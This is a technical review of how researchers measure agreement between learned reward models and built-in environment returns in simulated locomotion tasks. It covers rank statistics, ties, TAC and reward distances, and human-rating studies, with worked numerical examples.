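# Rank agreement between learned reward models and environment returns in locomotion tasks

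## Locomotion tasks, returns and ordinal ratings

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For many practical problems nobody can write a good reward by hand, so researchers train a reward model to supply one from human judgements of behaviour. They often test these models on simulated walking and running robots, because each simulated task has a built-in reward. An experimenter can hide that reward from the agent, train a reward model on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and then check whether the model ranks the robot's behaviours in the same order as the built-in reward does. Rank agreement is how closely the two orders match.

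The approach goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo without showing them the tasks' built-in rewards. People compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward from their choices. The researchers judged the trained agents by how much built-in reward they earned. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents came close to matching those trained directly on the built-in reward.

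### Terms

At each time step the agent observes a state, which for a robot is a list of numbers such as joint angles, heights and velocities. It then picks an action, here a list of torques (twisting forces) for the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. An episode is one attempt at the task, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a clip (many papers write "segment") is a short piece of a trajectory.

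The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted version,

γ⁰r₀ + γ¹r₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Discounting can change the order of two trajectories. A robot that starts fast and slows down beats one that collects the same rewards in reverse, although their plain sums are equal. "Environment return" here means the plain sum of the built-in rewards.

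### The simulated robots and their rewards

The tasks that recur in this work come from two benchmark families that run on MuJoCo, the older OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes Gym's maintained successor, which offers a set of built-in environments and a standard interface between training algorithms and environments.

HalfCheetah, from the Gym family, is a flat, two-dimensional running robot with six driven joints. The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, gives the reward for one step as

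reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared actions)

with speed in metres per second and each action between −1 and 1. The subtracted term, the control cost, discourages large torques, and with six joints it can never exceed 0.6 per step. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second with every action at half strength earns 5 − 0.15 = 4.85. Episodes always last 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, so the speed terms add up to 20 points for every metre covered. Distance therefore settles most of the order among HalfCheetah trajectories, and the control cost matters mainly between trajectories that cover nearly the same ground.

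Hopper is a one-legged robot with three driven joints. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, its reward has an extra term:

reward = 1 (while "healthy") + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared actions)

Healthy essentially means that the robot has not fallen, with its torso above a height of 0.7 metres and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. By default, the episode ends as soon as the robot is no longer healthy, or after 1,000 steps.

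The bonus and the early ending strongly affect the order. A hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000. One that travels at 2 metres per second and falls after 200 steps earns about 600, of which 400 comes from speed. Without the bonus, the totals would be 0 and 400, and the order would reverse. Adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the order of trajectories of equal length, but it can change the order of trajectories of different lengths. A reward model for Hopper therefore has to get this constant right, whereas it hardly matters for HalfCheetah.

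Small differences between versions of a task also change how returns are calculated. Before version 5, a bug in Gymnasium's Hopper gave the bonus for healthy steps on unhealthy steps too. Under the default settings, this adds at most one point per episode, because the episode ends at the first unhealthy step. The difference would be much larger if an experimenter turned off early termination.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes tasks designed so that researchers can read returns on one scale. Every locomotion task gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. A fall does not end the episode. Most of the rewards use a helper function that outputs 1 while a quantity such as torso height is within a target range, and can decline smoothly outside it. Designers then average or multiply several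 such terms.

The suite has its own cheetah task. *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, gives the task's reward as max(0, min(v/10, 1)), where v is forward speed, with no control penalty. Running backwards earns the same reward as standing still, whereas HalfCheetah penalises it, and all speeds above 10 metres per second earn the same reward. The two tasks therefore rank behaviour differently for much the same robot, so a reward model that agrees perfectly with one ranking would not agree perfectly with the other.

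For the four-legged Quadruped, *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) describes the walking and running reward as the product of an uprightness term and a forward-speed term. Because the terms are multiplied, a low value on either lowers the whole reward, so speed cannot make up for a robot being on its back. The reward for the two-legged Walker combines terms for an upright torso, torso height and forward speed. For the Humanoid-stand reward, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists an upright torso, a high head and little use of the joints.

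| Task | Family | Size of action | Built-in reward per step | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Gym | 6 | Forward speed minus control cost | 1,000 steps |
| Hopper | Gym | 3 | Bonus of 1 while healthy, plus forward speed, minus a small control cost | Up to 1,000 steps; ends on a fall |
| Cheetah-run | Control Suite | 6 | Forward speed divided by 10, kept between 0 and 1 | 1,000 steps |
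| Walker-walk, Walker-run | Control Suite | 6 | Upright torso, torso height, forward speed | 1,000 steps |
| Quadruped-walk, Quadruped-run | Control Suite | 12 | Uprightness times forward-speed term | 1,000 steps |
| Humanoid-stand | Control Suite | 21 | Upright torso, head height, low control | 1,000 steps |

### Reward models and the feedback behind them

Like the built-in reward function, a reward model takes in a state and an action and outputs a number. It is usually a neural network, which can be small for these tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses a single hidden layer of 10 or 100 units. Summing the outputs over a clip or trajectory gives the learned return. Individual steps have no reward labels, so training adjusts the network until the learned returns of whole clips fit the raters' feedback. White and colleagues'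 method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), does this by sorting clips into rating classes. Kharyal and colleagues' method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), ranks clips in the order of their ratings.

This kind of feedback does not determine the units of the reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's outputs to a mean of zero and a constant spread because comparisons do not fix the reward's zero point. A learned return of 12 and an environment return of 640 may describe the same trajectory equally well, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Experimenters can instead compare rankings, using a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau-b or the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which applies tau-b to trajectories.

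Raters can judge clips in several ways. A preference is a choice of the better of two clips. An ordinal rating assigns a single clip to a class from 0, the worst, to n − 1, the best. A full ranking puts a whole set of clips in order. Ten clips form 45 pairs, of which one preference orders a single pair and a full ranking orders all 45. If a rater calls three clips bad, four neutral and three good, the ratings order the 33 pairs whose clips are in different classes, but not the 12 pairs whose clips are in the same class.

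White and colleagues argue for ratings because preferences are purely relative. A person who sees two poor clips can pick one or call them equal, but cannot record that both are poor. Kharyal and colleagues point out that comparing pairs also requires raters to assess twice as many clips for the same number of labels.

Evidence is mixed on whether comparisons or ratings suit people better. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially for continuous control. White and colleagues report that people found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns consistency and the second effort, and choosing among a few rating classes is easier than giving a numerical score.

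Ratings are ordinal, meaning that only their order is meaningful. A "neutral" clip need not lie halfway between a "bad" one and a "good" one, and two raters may set the boundaries between these categories differently. R4 uses only the order, so it discards the absolute information (such as "both are bad") that was a reason to use ratings in the first place.

### Why experimenters hide a reward they already have

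Researchers learn rewards from ratings on tasks that already have a reward so that they can check the learned one against it. In the applications that motivate the research, such as a robot that cleans a table, no trustworthy reward exists, and Christiano and colleagues note that researchers can then only judge the behaviour qualitatively. A benchmark with a hidden reward allows a numerical test of the same method. The test is limited because the built-in reward reflects what a benchmark designer chose to reward, which is not always what a person watching the robot would call good movement.

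If an episode ends when the robot falls, the learner can infer that something about falling matters, even if it never sees a reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced such endings in their robotics tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn from feedback. As a result, their hidden reward for Hopper differs from the one in the standard documentation, and returns from the two versions are not directly comparable.

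A hidden reward also lets researchers replace the human with a simulated rater, a program that computes a clip's environment return and converts it into a rating. For their fixed-dataset experiments, Kharyal and colleagues first trained an agent on the built-in reward and stored its trajectories with their returns. They then set a series of thresholds and gave rating k to any trajectory whose return fell between thresholds k and k + 1. They drew equal numbers of trajectories from each rating class, with six classes for HalfCheetah. To simulate preferences, the program only has to pick the clip with the higher return.

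The thresholds between rating classes determine which clips a simulated rater can tell apart. White and colleagues divided the largest possible range of reward for a clip into equal classes. With five equal classes on the Control Suite's scale, every cheetah slower than 2 metres per second would fall in the lowest class, which might include nearly everything an agent does early in training.

Kharyal and colleagues used uneven thresholds when ratings arrived during training. For Cheetah-run the first 40 ratings used 17 classes, packed closely at the low end, and later ratings used 10 classes with edges at 0, 30, 60, 100, 200 and so on up to 600, 800 and 1,000. In speeds, the later scheme separates a crawl of 0.2 metres per second from one of 0.4, yet gives the same top rating to 8 and to 10. (The thresholds cover the range of a full episode while the clips last 50 steps and can earn at most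 50, so the program presumably scales the clip returns up.)

Simulated raters are inexpensive and consistent. They let White and colleagues request 1,000 ratings on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped without using human raters. But a simulated rater makes no errors unless the experimenter adds them, and its ratings reflect only what the built-in reward measures. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that simulated feedback lacks the systematic biases of human feedback, so they ran a small study with human raters.

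### From ratings to a trained policy

The claim that ratings can stand in for a benchmark's reward depends on four steps.

1. The ratings order clips as the environment return does.
2. The trained reward model reproduces the order of the ratings.
3. That order carries over to trajectories that nobody rated.
4. A policy trained on the reward model earns a high environment return.

With a simulated rater, step 1 holds by construction for every pair of clips in different classes, so those experiments can test only the other three steps. Success at step 4 does not show that the earlier steps hold. On Ant, another four-legged MuJoCo robot, Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback led to clearly better policies than simulated feedback that matched the built-in reward exactly. They had asked the human raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and they attribute the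 advantage to that instruction. In this case, judgements that departed from the environment's order produced a policy with a higher environment return.

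## Measures of agreement between two orderings

Several statistics can compare the environment returns of a set of clips with their learned returns. They give different numbers for the same clips because they treat gaps, misplacements and ties differently.

The following six clips serve as the example throughout.

| Clip | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment return | 100 | 300 | 350 | 600 | 800 | 900 |
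| Learned return | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank by environment return | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank by learned return | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

### Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau

Six clips form 15 pairs. The model orders a pair correctly if the clip with the higher environment return also has the higher learned return. Here it gets three pairs wrong (B and C, D and E, D and F) and the other 12 right, so its pairwise accuracy is 12/15 = 0.80. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a score near 0 would mean that the model ranked the clips in nearly the reverse order.

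Kendall's tau uses the same counts on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

For the six clips this gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. If no two clips have the same return, every pair is either correct or wrong. With a pairwise accuracy of a, the share of wrong pairs is then 1 − a, and

tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 0.80 therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.60, and random guessing to a tau of 0. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts rewards for robot-arm tasks from camera images. It explains a tau of 0.5 as 75% of "consecutive pairs" in the right order, but its formula uses all pairs, and the two percentages can differ. In the example, the model orders only three of the five neighbouring pairs correctly, or 60%, because neighbours are the hardest clips to tell apart.

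Accuracy also depends on which pairs the experimenter counts. Krack and colleagues leave out pairs whose normalised rewards differ by less than 0.01. A similar rule excluding pairs of clips less than 100 points apart would remove only the pair B and C, and accuracy would rise from 0.80 to 12/14, or 0.86, with no change in the model. They also compute accuracy over pairs that can come from different trajectories but compute tau within single trajectories, so the formula above cannot convert one of their figures into the other.

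Neither measure accounts for how far apart two clips are. Misordering B and C, which differ by 50 points, counts as much as misordering A and F, which differ by 800.

### Spearman's and Pearson's correlation

Spearman's correlation looks at how far each clip has moved from its proper place. Without ties, its formula is

Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of clips and d is the difference between a clip's two ranks. The six values of d², from A to F, are 0, 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1. They sum to 8, and the result is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

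Spearman's formula squares the differences in rank, so one badly misplaced clip counts for more than several small errors. Swapping B and C adds 2 to the sum, while placing D above both E and F adds 6. In tau, the first error is one wrong pair and the second is two. Spearman's correlation is usually larger than tau on the same data, so a Spearman of 0.77 in one paper and a tau of 0.60 in another may describe equally good models.

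Pearson's correlation works with the returns themselves. If x is the environment return, y the learned return, and x̄ and ȳ their averages,

Pearson = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. For the six clips it is 0.86. If the model gave clip D a learned return of 90 instead of 9, the order of the clips would stay the same, so accuracy, tau and Spearman would not change, but Pearson would fall to 0.20.

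Both responses are defensible. It seems unfair to penalize a model for the spacing of its scores when the ratings are only ordinal. But an agent trained on that model would have a far stronger incentive to behave as in clip D, the third-best clip, and the rank measures would not reflect this.

| Measure | Value for the six clips | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.80 | Size of the gaps in return; how far a clip is out of place, except through the number of wrong pairs |
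| Kendall's tau | 0.60 | The same as pairwise accuracy |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.77 | Size of the gaps in return |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.86 | Units and zero point of the returns |

None of the four measures depends on the units or zero point of the learned return, so they cannot show whether the model rates all six clips as poor or all six as excellent.

### Ties and the ceiling they set

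Clips with the same rating are tied. Suppose a rater calls A and B bad, C and D neutral, and E and F good. Of the 15 pairs, 12 are now ordered and three are tied: A and B, C and D, and E and F. The model's three errors are all among the ordered pairs, so it orders nine of those 12 correctly.

Kendall's tau-b adjusts for ties by changing the denominator:

tau-b = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / √(pairs untied in the ratings × pairs untied in the learned returns)

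The value for the example is (9 − 3)/√(12 × 15) = 0.45. The same reward model scored 0.60 against the environment returns. Its score is lower here because it ordered all three of the tied pairs correctly, but pairs tied in the ratings don't count as agreements.

A model that ordered all six clips as the environment does would get all 12 rated pairs right but score only 12/√(12 × 15) = √(12/15), or 0.89. Whenever the ratings contain ties and the learned returns do not, the maximum tau-b is the square root of the share of pairs that the ratings order. With many clips spread evenly over the classes, this maximum is about 0.71 for two classes, 0.82 for three, 0.91 for six and 0.95 for ten. It is higher than 0.82 for six clips in three classes because a smaller share of the pairs are tied in so small a set. Uneven classes lower the maximum sharply. If a rater puts 90% of the clips in one class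 and 5% in each of two others, no model without ties can score above 0.43.

A low tau-b against ratings may therefore reflect coarse ratings rather than a poor model. Dividing tau-b by its ceiling removes this effect. In the example, 0.45/0.89 gives 0.50. The formula 2a − 1 gives the same value for the 12 rated pairs, since the model ordered 75% of them correctly.

Tau-b can also give a higher score to the less informative of two models. A model that gave A and B the same learned return, C and D a higher one, and E and F the highest would match the ratings exactly, including the ties, and score 1.00. A model that reproduced the environment's full order would score 0.89. Against the environment returns, the first model would score 0.89 and the second 1.00.

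Comparing the learned return directly with the environment return produces few ties, because two sums of real-valued rewards are rarely equal. Ties can still occur where a built-in reward is flat, as Cheetah-run's is for standing still and running backwards. If a model assigns the same learned return to every clip, it orders no pairs correctly or incorrectly, so tau-b becomes 0/0 and is undefined rather than zero.

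### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a measure of reward quality on tau-b. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) starts from a person's preferences over pairs of trajectories. The experimenter computes each trajectory's discounted return under the reward function in question, orders the same pairs by that return, and calculates

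TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function order the same way.
- Q is the number they order in opposite ways.
- X₀ is the number tied only under the reward function.
- Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's judgement.

The score is 1 if the reward function reproduces every preference and −1 if it reverses every one.

The person can skip pairs, because TAC is computed only over the pairs they judged. If neither the judgements nor the learned returns contain ties, TAC equals 2a − 1, where a is the pairwise accuracy on the judged pairs. A second reward function can also replace the person as the reference. Kharyal and colleagues do this to compare learned rewards with the environment's. This comparison does not use their simulated ratings, so the rating classes do not cap the score.

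TAC can also rank uncertain outcomes by their expected return, as an example from Muslimani and colleagues shows. A reward function gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The person's ordering and the reward function's agree on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With four items, one wrong pair lowers TAC by a third of a point however serious the error is, and here the error concerns whether a risk of crashing is acceptable.

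TAC uses discounted returns, so it differs from a tau-b computed on the plain sums that define the environment return here. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode carry 63% of the total weight, so TAC mostly reflects the robot's early behavior. A published TAC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the discount factor. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, reports tau-b on plain returns and TAC on discounted ones separately.

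Muslimani and colleagues also tested how many trajectories the measure needs. They scored 54 reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with smaller samples chosen to include low, medium and high returns. They compared the scores from each smaller sample with those from the full set using Kendall's tau, which averaged 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. A tau of 0.83 means that the small sample put roughly 91% of the pairs of reward functions in the same order as the large one. That is good enough to tell a poor reward function from a good one, but it is weak evidence for ranking similar ones. The grid world is also far simpler than a locomotion task.

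### Changes to the reward that leave TAC unchanged

Two reward functions can look different and still reward the same behaviour. A useful measure should give them the same score, and Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC does so for two kinds of change to the reward function, provided that trajectories are infinitely long.

A positive linear change replaces each reward r with αr + β, where α > 0. This multiplies every infinite discounted return by α and shifts it by β/(1 − γ), so the order stays the same. In finite episodes, adding β is guaranteed to preserve the order only if all trajectories have the same length, as they do in HalfCheetah but not in Hopper.

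The other is potential-based shaping, a standard way of giving an agent more frequent guidance. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A proof by Ng and colleagues from 1999 established that this leaves the best policy unchanged. When the shaped rewards of a trajectory are added up, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Over T steps, only the ends remain:

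shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the trajectory never ends and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the final term vanishes. If all trajectories also start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states when comparing expected returns, shaping subtracts the same amount from each and their order does not change. Muslimani and colleagues show that the shared start is necessary, because for any two different distributions of starting states, some potential will reverse the order of the trajectories that begin from them.

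Clips meet neither condition. They usually come from different points in an episode, so they start in different states, and they are short enough for the final term to matter. With γ = 0.99, the potential of the last state in a 50-step clip still has about 61% of its undiscounted weight.

Suppose two 50-step clips start from the same pose. One earns 20 and ends with the robot crouching, in a state with potential 0. The other earns 18 and ends with the robot upright, in a state with potential 5. Apart from a term that both clips share, shaping adds nothing to the crouching clip and about 3.0 to the upright one. Without the shared term, the totals are 20 and about 21, so shaping reverses the order of the clips even though the best policy does not change.

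Reward models that take in only a state and an action can learn such a term too, because in these simulators the state and action determine the next state. Poor agreement on clips therefore does not prove that a model would lead to bad behaviour. False alarms are less likely on full episodes, because almost nothing remains of the final potential after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, although differences between starting states still matter.

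### Four levels of comparison

The same statistics can compare rewards at different levels:

- **Single states.** The experimenter pools steps from many trajectories and compares the learned reward of each step with its environment reward.
- **Steps within a trajectory.** The comparison runs along one trajectory at a time, and the experimenter averages the results. It shows whether the learned reward rises and falls at the right moments.
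- **Whole trajectories.** The experimenter compares returns, as in the six-clip example.
- **Policies.** Each policy produces several trajectories, and the experimenter compares the average returns.

Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another, and small examples are enough to show it.

If the environment reward in a running task is forward speed and the learned reward is the square root of speed, the two rewards rank all single states in the same order, but they can rank trajectories differently. For example, one robot stands still for one step and then moves at 9 metres per second for the next, while another moves at 4 metres per second on both steps. Their environment returns are 9 and 8, but their learned returns are 0 + 3 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4, so the learned reward ranks the slower trajectory first.

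This example is relevant to a common justification for measuring agreement state by state, which is that preferences determine a reward only up to a change that preserves its order. Adikari and colleagues give this reason for making Spearman's correlation over single states their primary measure. The reasoning is correct for the returns of whole clips, which raters compare, but not for the rewards of single steps, because changing step rewards while preserving their order can change which clip has the larger sum.

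Conversely, a model can get every return right but misorder the rewards within each trajectory. Suppose one trajectory has environment rewards of 1, 2 and 3, another has 11, 12 and 13, and the model assigns 3, 2 and 1 to the first and 13, 12 and 11 to the second. Both learned returns are correct, at 6 and 36, but the correlation within each trajectory is −1 because the model gives the highest reward to the step with the lowest environment reward. Pooling all six steps would hide this, because the large difference between the two trajectories dominates and Pearson's correlation is 0.95.

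Rank measures ignore the size of the gaps between trajectories' scores, but those sizes matter when comparing policies. In the following case, each policy produces two trajectories.

| | Environment returns | Average | Learned returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic policy | 100 and 900 | 500 | 1 and 6 | 3.5 |
| Steady policy | 400 and 450 | 425 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |

The model orders all four trajectories correctly, so tau is 1.00, but it gives the steady policy a higher average return than the erratic one, while the environment does the reverse. Perfect rank agreement between trajectories therefore does not guarantee that the learned reward ranks policies correctly. This kind of error can affect the trained policy directly because reinforcement learning maximises an average return.

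Published results show a similar split. On a version of Hopper with separate rewards for speed, jump height and energy use, Adikari and colleagues found that their method scored 0.945 on single states, against 0.648 for a rival, FPbRL, but 0.856 on TAC, against 0.933 for FPbRL. The trajectory-level gap is less certain than the large lead on single states, because the researchers obtained their trajectories by running each policy in a population, and their method trains a population of six. Six trajectories form only 15 pairs, so one wrong pair lowers tau by 0.13.

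### Distances between reward functions

Another family of measures compares two reward functions directly, without ranking trajectories or training a policy. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers wanted an alternative to the usual test of training a policy on the learned reward and measuring its environment return. If that policy does badly, they cannot tell from the test whether the reward model or the training algorithm was at fault.

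The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, works in two stages. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form that removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of an actual step, while S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently of one another from a dataset. If someone adds a shaping term to R, the changes to the four parts of the formula cancel out. EPIC then computes Pearson's correlation between the two converted rewards over many steps and turns it into a distance:

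distance = √((1 − Pearson) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent up to shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It removes shaping at each step, which avoids the problem of where a clip ends.

The weakness is that the independent draws pair states that could never follow each other, such as a robot in mid-stride and the same robot lying on its back a twentieth of a second later. A handwritten formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network has not been trained on anything like it, so its output may be arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics to stay close to transitions that can occur. In a bouncing-balls task and a robotic-arm task, they found that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on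 learned rewards better than EPIC did. However, DARD needs an adequate dynamics model and assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same when the agent is deployed.

STARC (Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a more general family of distances that also standardise both rewards before comparing them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) groups STARC with EPIC and DARD as measures that require the true reward, and gives this as a reason to choose TAC, which requires only a person's preferences.

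That reason matters little on a benchmark, because the experimenter has the built-in reward, and computing TAC between the learned and environment rewards requires it just as much as EPIC does. The choice of measure there depends on the level of comparison. EPIC and DARD compare rewards step by step and respond to the size of the differences, whereas TAC compares the order of whole trajectories.

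## Whether human ratings follow the environment return

Simulated ratings are designed to rank clips by environment return, so the first step of the argument holds for them. Whether human ratings do the same has to be tested, and only a few studies have collected human ratings of locomotion clips.

### Six people rating Hopper

The most detailed evidence comes from a user study of eight people by Kharyal and colleagues. Seven rated Reacher, a robot arm that has to bring its tip to a target, and six rated Hopper. Seven of the eight gave a branch of computing as their expertise, and three of those named reinforcement learning.

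To make the Hopper clips, the researchers trained an agent for 1,500 episodes and sampled its trajectories at random. A clip lasted at most 200 steps and ended sooner if the robot fell. The researchers had found 50-step clips too short to judge. Participants read instructions, practised for as long as they liked and then rated 115 clips. They could replay or skip clips. They chose their own scale, with at least two classes, and could extend it while rating, for example by giving −1 to a clip worse than anything they had rated 0. The researchers drew 100 ratings per person for training.

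Participants used between 4 and 12 classes. The classes were very uneven in size, and some contained a single clip. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, which a simulated rater does only when the returns fall on either side of a threshold. (The released dataset's description gives an average of 6.57 classes for Hopper. Six people cannot produce that average but seven can, so the dataset may include someone whom the study left out.)

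Kharyal and colleagues interpret the different ratings in one passage as preferences that the environment reward fails to capture. In another, they attribute the slightly better results of simulated ratings to the absence of human noise. Both may be true, but plots of returns within each rating class cannot show how much of the spread comes from preference and how much from noise.

### What the trained agents earned

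The researchers trained five reward models on each participant's ratings and one agent on each model. On Hopper, the agents trained with R4 earned an average environment return of 1,410, against 724 for those trained with RbRL (p = 0.0055). Both methods used the same people's ratings, so most of this difference comes from the training method. Neither figure measures how well the ratings followed the return.

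The returns are also modest. On average, the RbRL agents did worse than a hopper that stands still, which earns about 1,000. An average of 1,410 could come from a slow hopper that never falls, or from a fast one that falls a third of the way through the episode. The best clip in the released dataset earned 826 points in at most 200 steps, and an agent that kept up that pace for 1,000 steps would earn more than 4,100.

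Kharyal and colleagues also report only a small gap between R4 agents trained on human ratings and those trained on simulated ones. They plot this comparison only for Reacher, which is not a locomotion task. Even for Reacher, the size of the gap is uncertain. R4 agents earned −27.7 with human ratings and −19.9 in a separate experiment with simulated ratings (values closer to zero are better). The two experiments may differ in the number of clips and classes, but the difference of about 8 points is nearly half the 17-point gap between R4 and RbRL on human ratings.

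### The missing rank correlation

Kharyal and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between the human ratings and the environment returns, and nobody else appears to have published one. It would be simple to calculate, because the public dataset contains each participant's clips, their ratings, and the clips' environment returns.

An analyst would need to compute Kendall's tau-b separately for each participant, since one participant's 3 may mean the same as another's 7. The analyst would also need to divide each result by the highest value possible for that participant. With evenly filled classes and no ties among the returns, that maximum is 0.87 for a participant who used four classes and 0.96 for one who used twelve. Both maximums are lower when the classes are unevenly filled.

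A high correlation on Hopper could still be misleading. A robot that falls early has little time to collect reward, and participants had instructions to rate early falls lowest. Ratings and returns would therefore correlate to some extent even if participants noticed only whether the robot fell. Recomputing the correlation on only the full 200-step clips would show whether ratings and returns also match on how well the robot hops.

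### Ratings from 20 novices

In an earlier study, White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no experience of the simulated robots. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer, a robot that swims by bending its body, and six on Hopper. Each participant saw sample videos of good and bad behaviour, then completed two 30-minute sessions in random order. In one session, they sorted clips of one to two seconds into two rating classes while the agent was learning. In the other, they compared pairs of clips. Participants averaged 14 ratings a minute, or about 420 per session.

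For Cheetah and Swimmer, participants received the same goal that the built-in reward encodes, such as moving right as fast as possible. The environment return is therefore a fair measure for these tasks. White and colleagues used it to evaluate the trained agents but not the ratings themselves, so their evidence on whether ratings follow the return is indirect. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

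One Cheetah agent trained on ratings ended with a reward below −10. All the other runs, including those trained on comparisons, ended with positive rewards, usually above 20. These are probably not full-episode returns on the standard scale, where 20 points correspond to one metre. On a task that rewards forward speed, a negative total means that the robot moved backwards or that its control penalty exceeded its reward for speed. White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task.

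They then plotted the results for the three best participants in each task, arguing that it may be more meaningful to look at people who performed reasonably. This shows how well the method works with good raters, but it leaves out the person whose ratings are most likely to have contradicted the environment return. One of the paper's authors also supplied ratings for both tasks and obtained better agents than the novices did, although from only one run per task. This suggests that the quality of the ratings limited the novices' results.

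On Hopper, White and colleagues asked participants to rate backflips highly. The built-in return cannot measure success at this task, because a robot counts as having fallen almost as soon as it begins a flip, so they judged videos of the best policies instead. They preferred the backflip learned from ratings to the one learned from comparisons. If participants followed the instruction, their ratings should correlate poorly or even negatively with the built-in return.

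Human ratings can depart from the environment return because the rater makes a mistake, changes standards during the session, or judges by a different goal. Each cause leaves a different pattern in the data.

### Mistakes on similar clips

In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) compared human judgements directly with the environment return, using comparisons rather than ratings. People watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better met an instruction, which for Cheetah-run was to run as fast as possible. Their choices matched the order of the returns less often when the returns were closer. The instruction and the reward have the same goal in this task, so most mismatches were presumably mistakes.

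On Cheetah-run, a robot moving at 5.0 metres per second earns 25 points in 50 steps, and one moving at 5.2 earns 26. Few people could tell the two apart by eye. A person rating single clips has the same problem near the boundary between two classes. Someone who means to call every speed above 5 "good" may well swap the labels of clips at 4.9 and 5.1, but is unlikely to swap those of clips at 2 and 8.

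If mistakes of this kind explain the disagreement, it should nearly vanish when the two clips in a pair have very different returns. Mu and colleagues show that a common selection method, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, tends to select pairs with similar returns. Raters would therefore look less reliable on a dataset built this way than on randomly chosen pairs.

People also make careless errors on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming, rather than measuring, that 10% of answers were random, however large the difference between the clips. About half of those would be right by chance, leaving 5% of all answers wrong. Even a rater who shared the environment's goal exactly and saw every difference between the clips would then reach a pairwise accuracy of 0.95 and a tau of 0.90.

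Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings, so they do relatively little harm to the learned order. R4's loss, for example, can tolerate them as long as better clips still get higher ratings on average.

### A standard that shifts

White and colleagues suggest that limited attention and fatigue may cause inconsistent ratings, but leave measuring their effect to future work. Fatigue was probably mild in the study by Kharyal and colleagues. Participants rated the task's mental demand at 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three participants did not receive the questionnaire.

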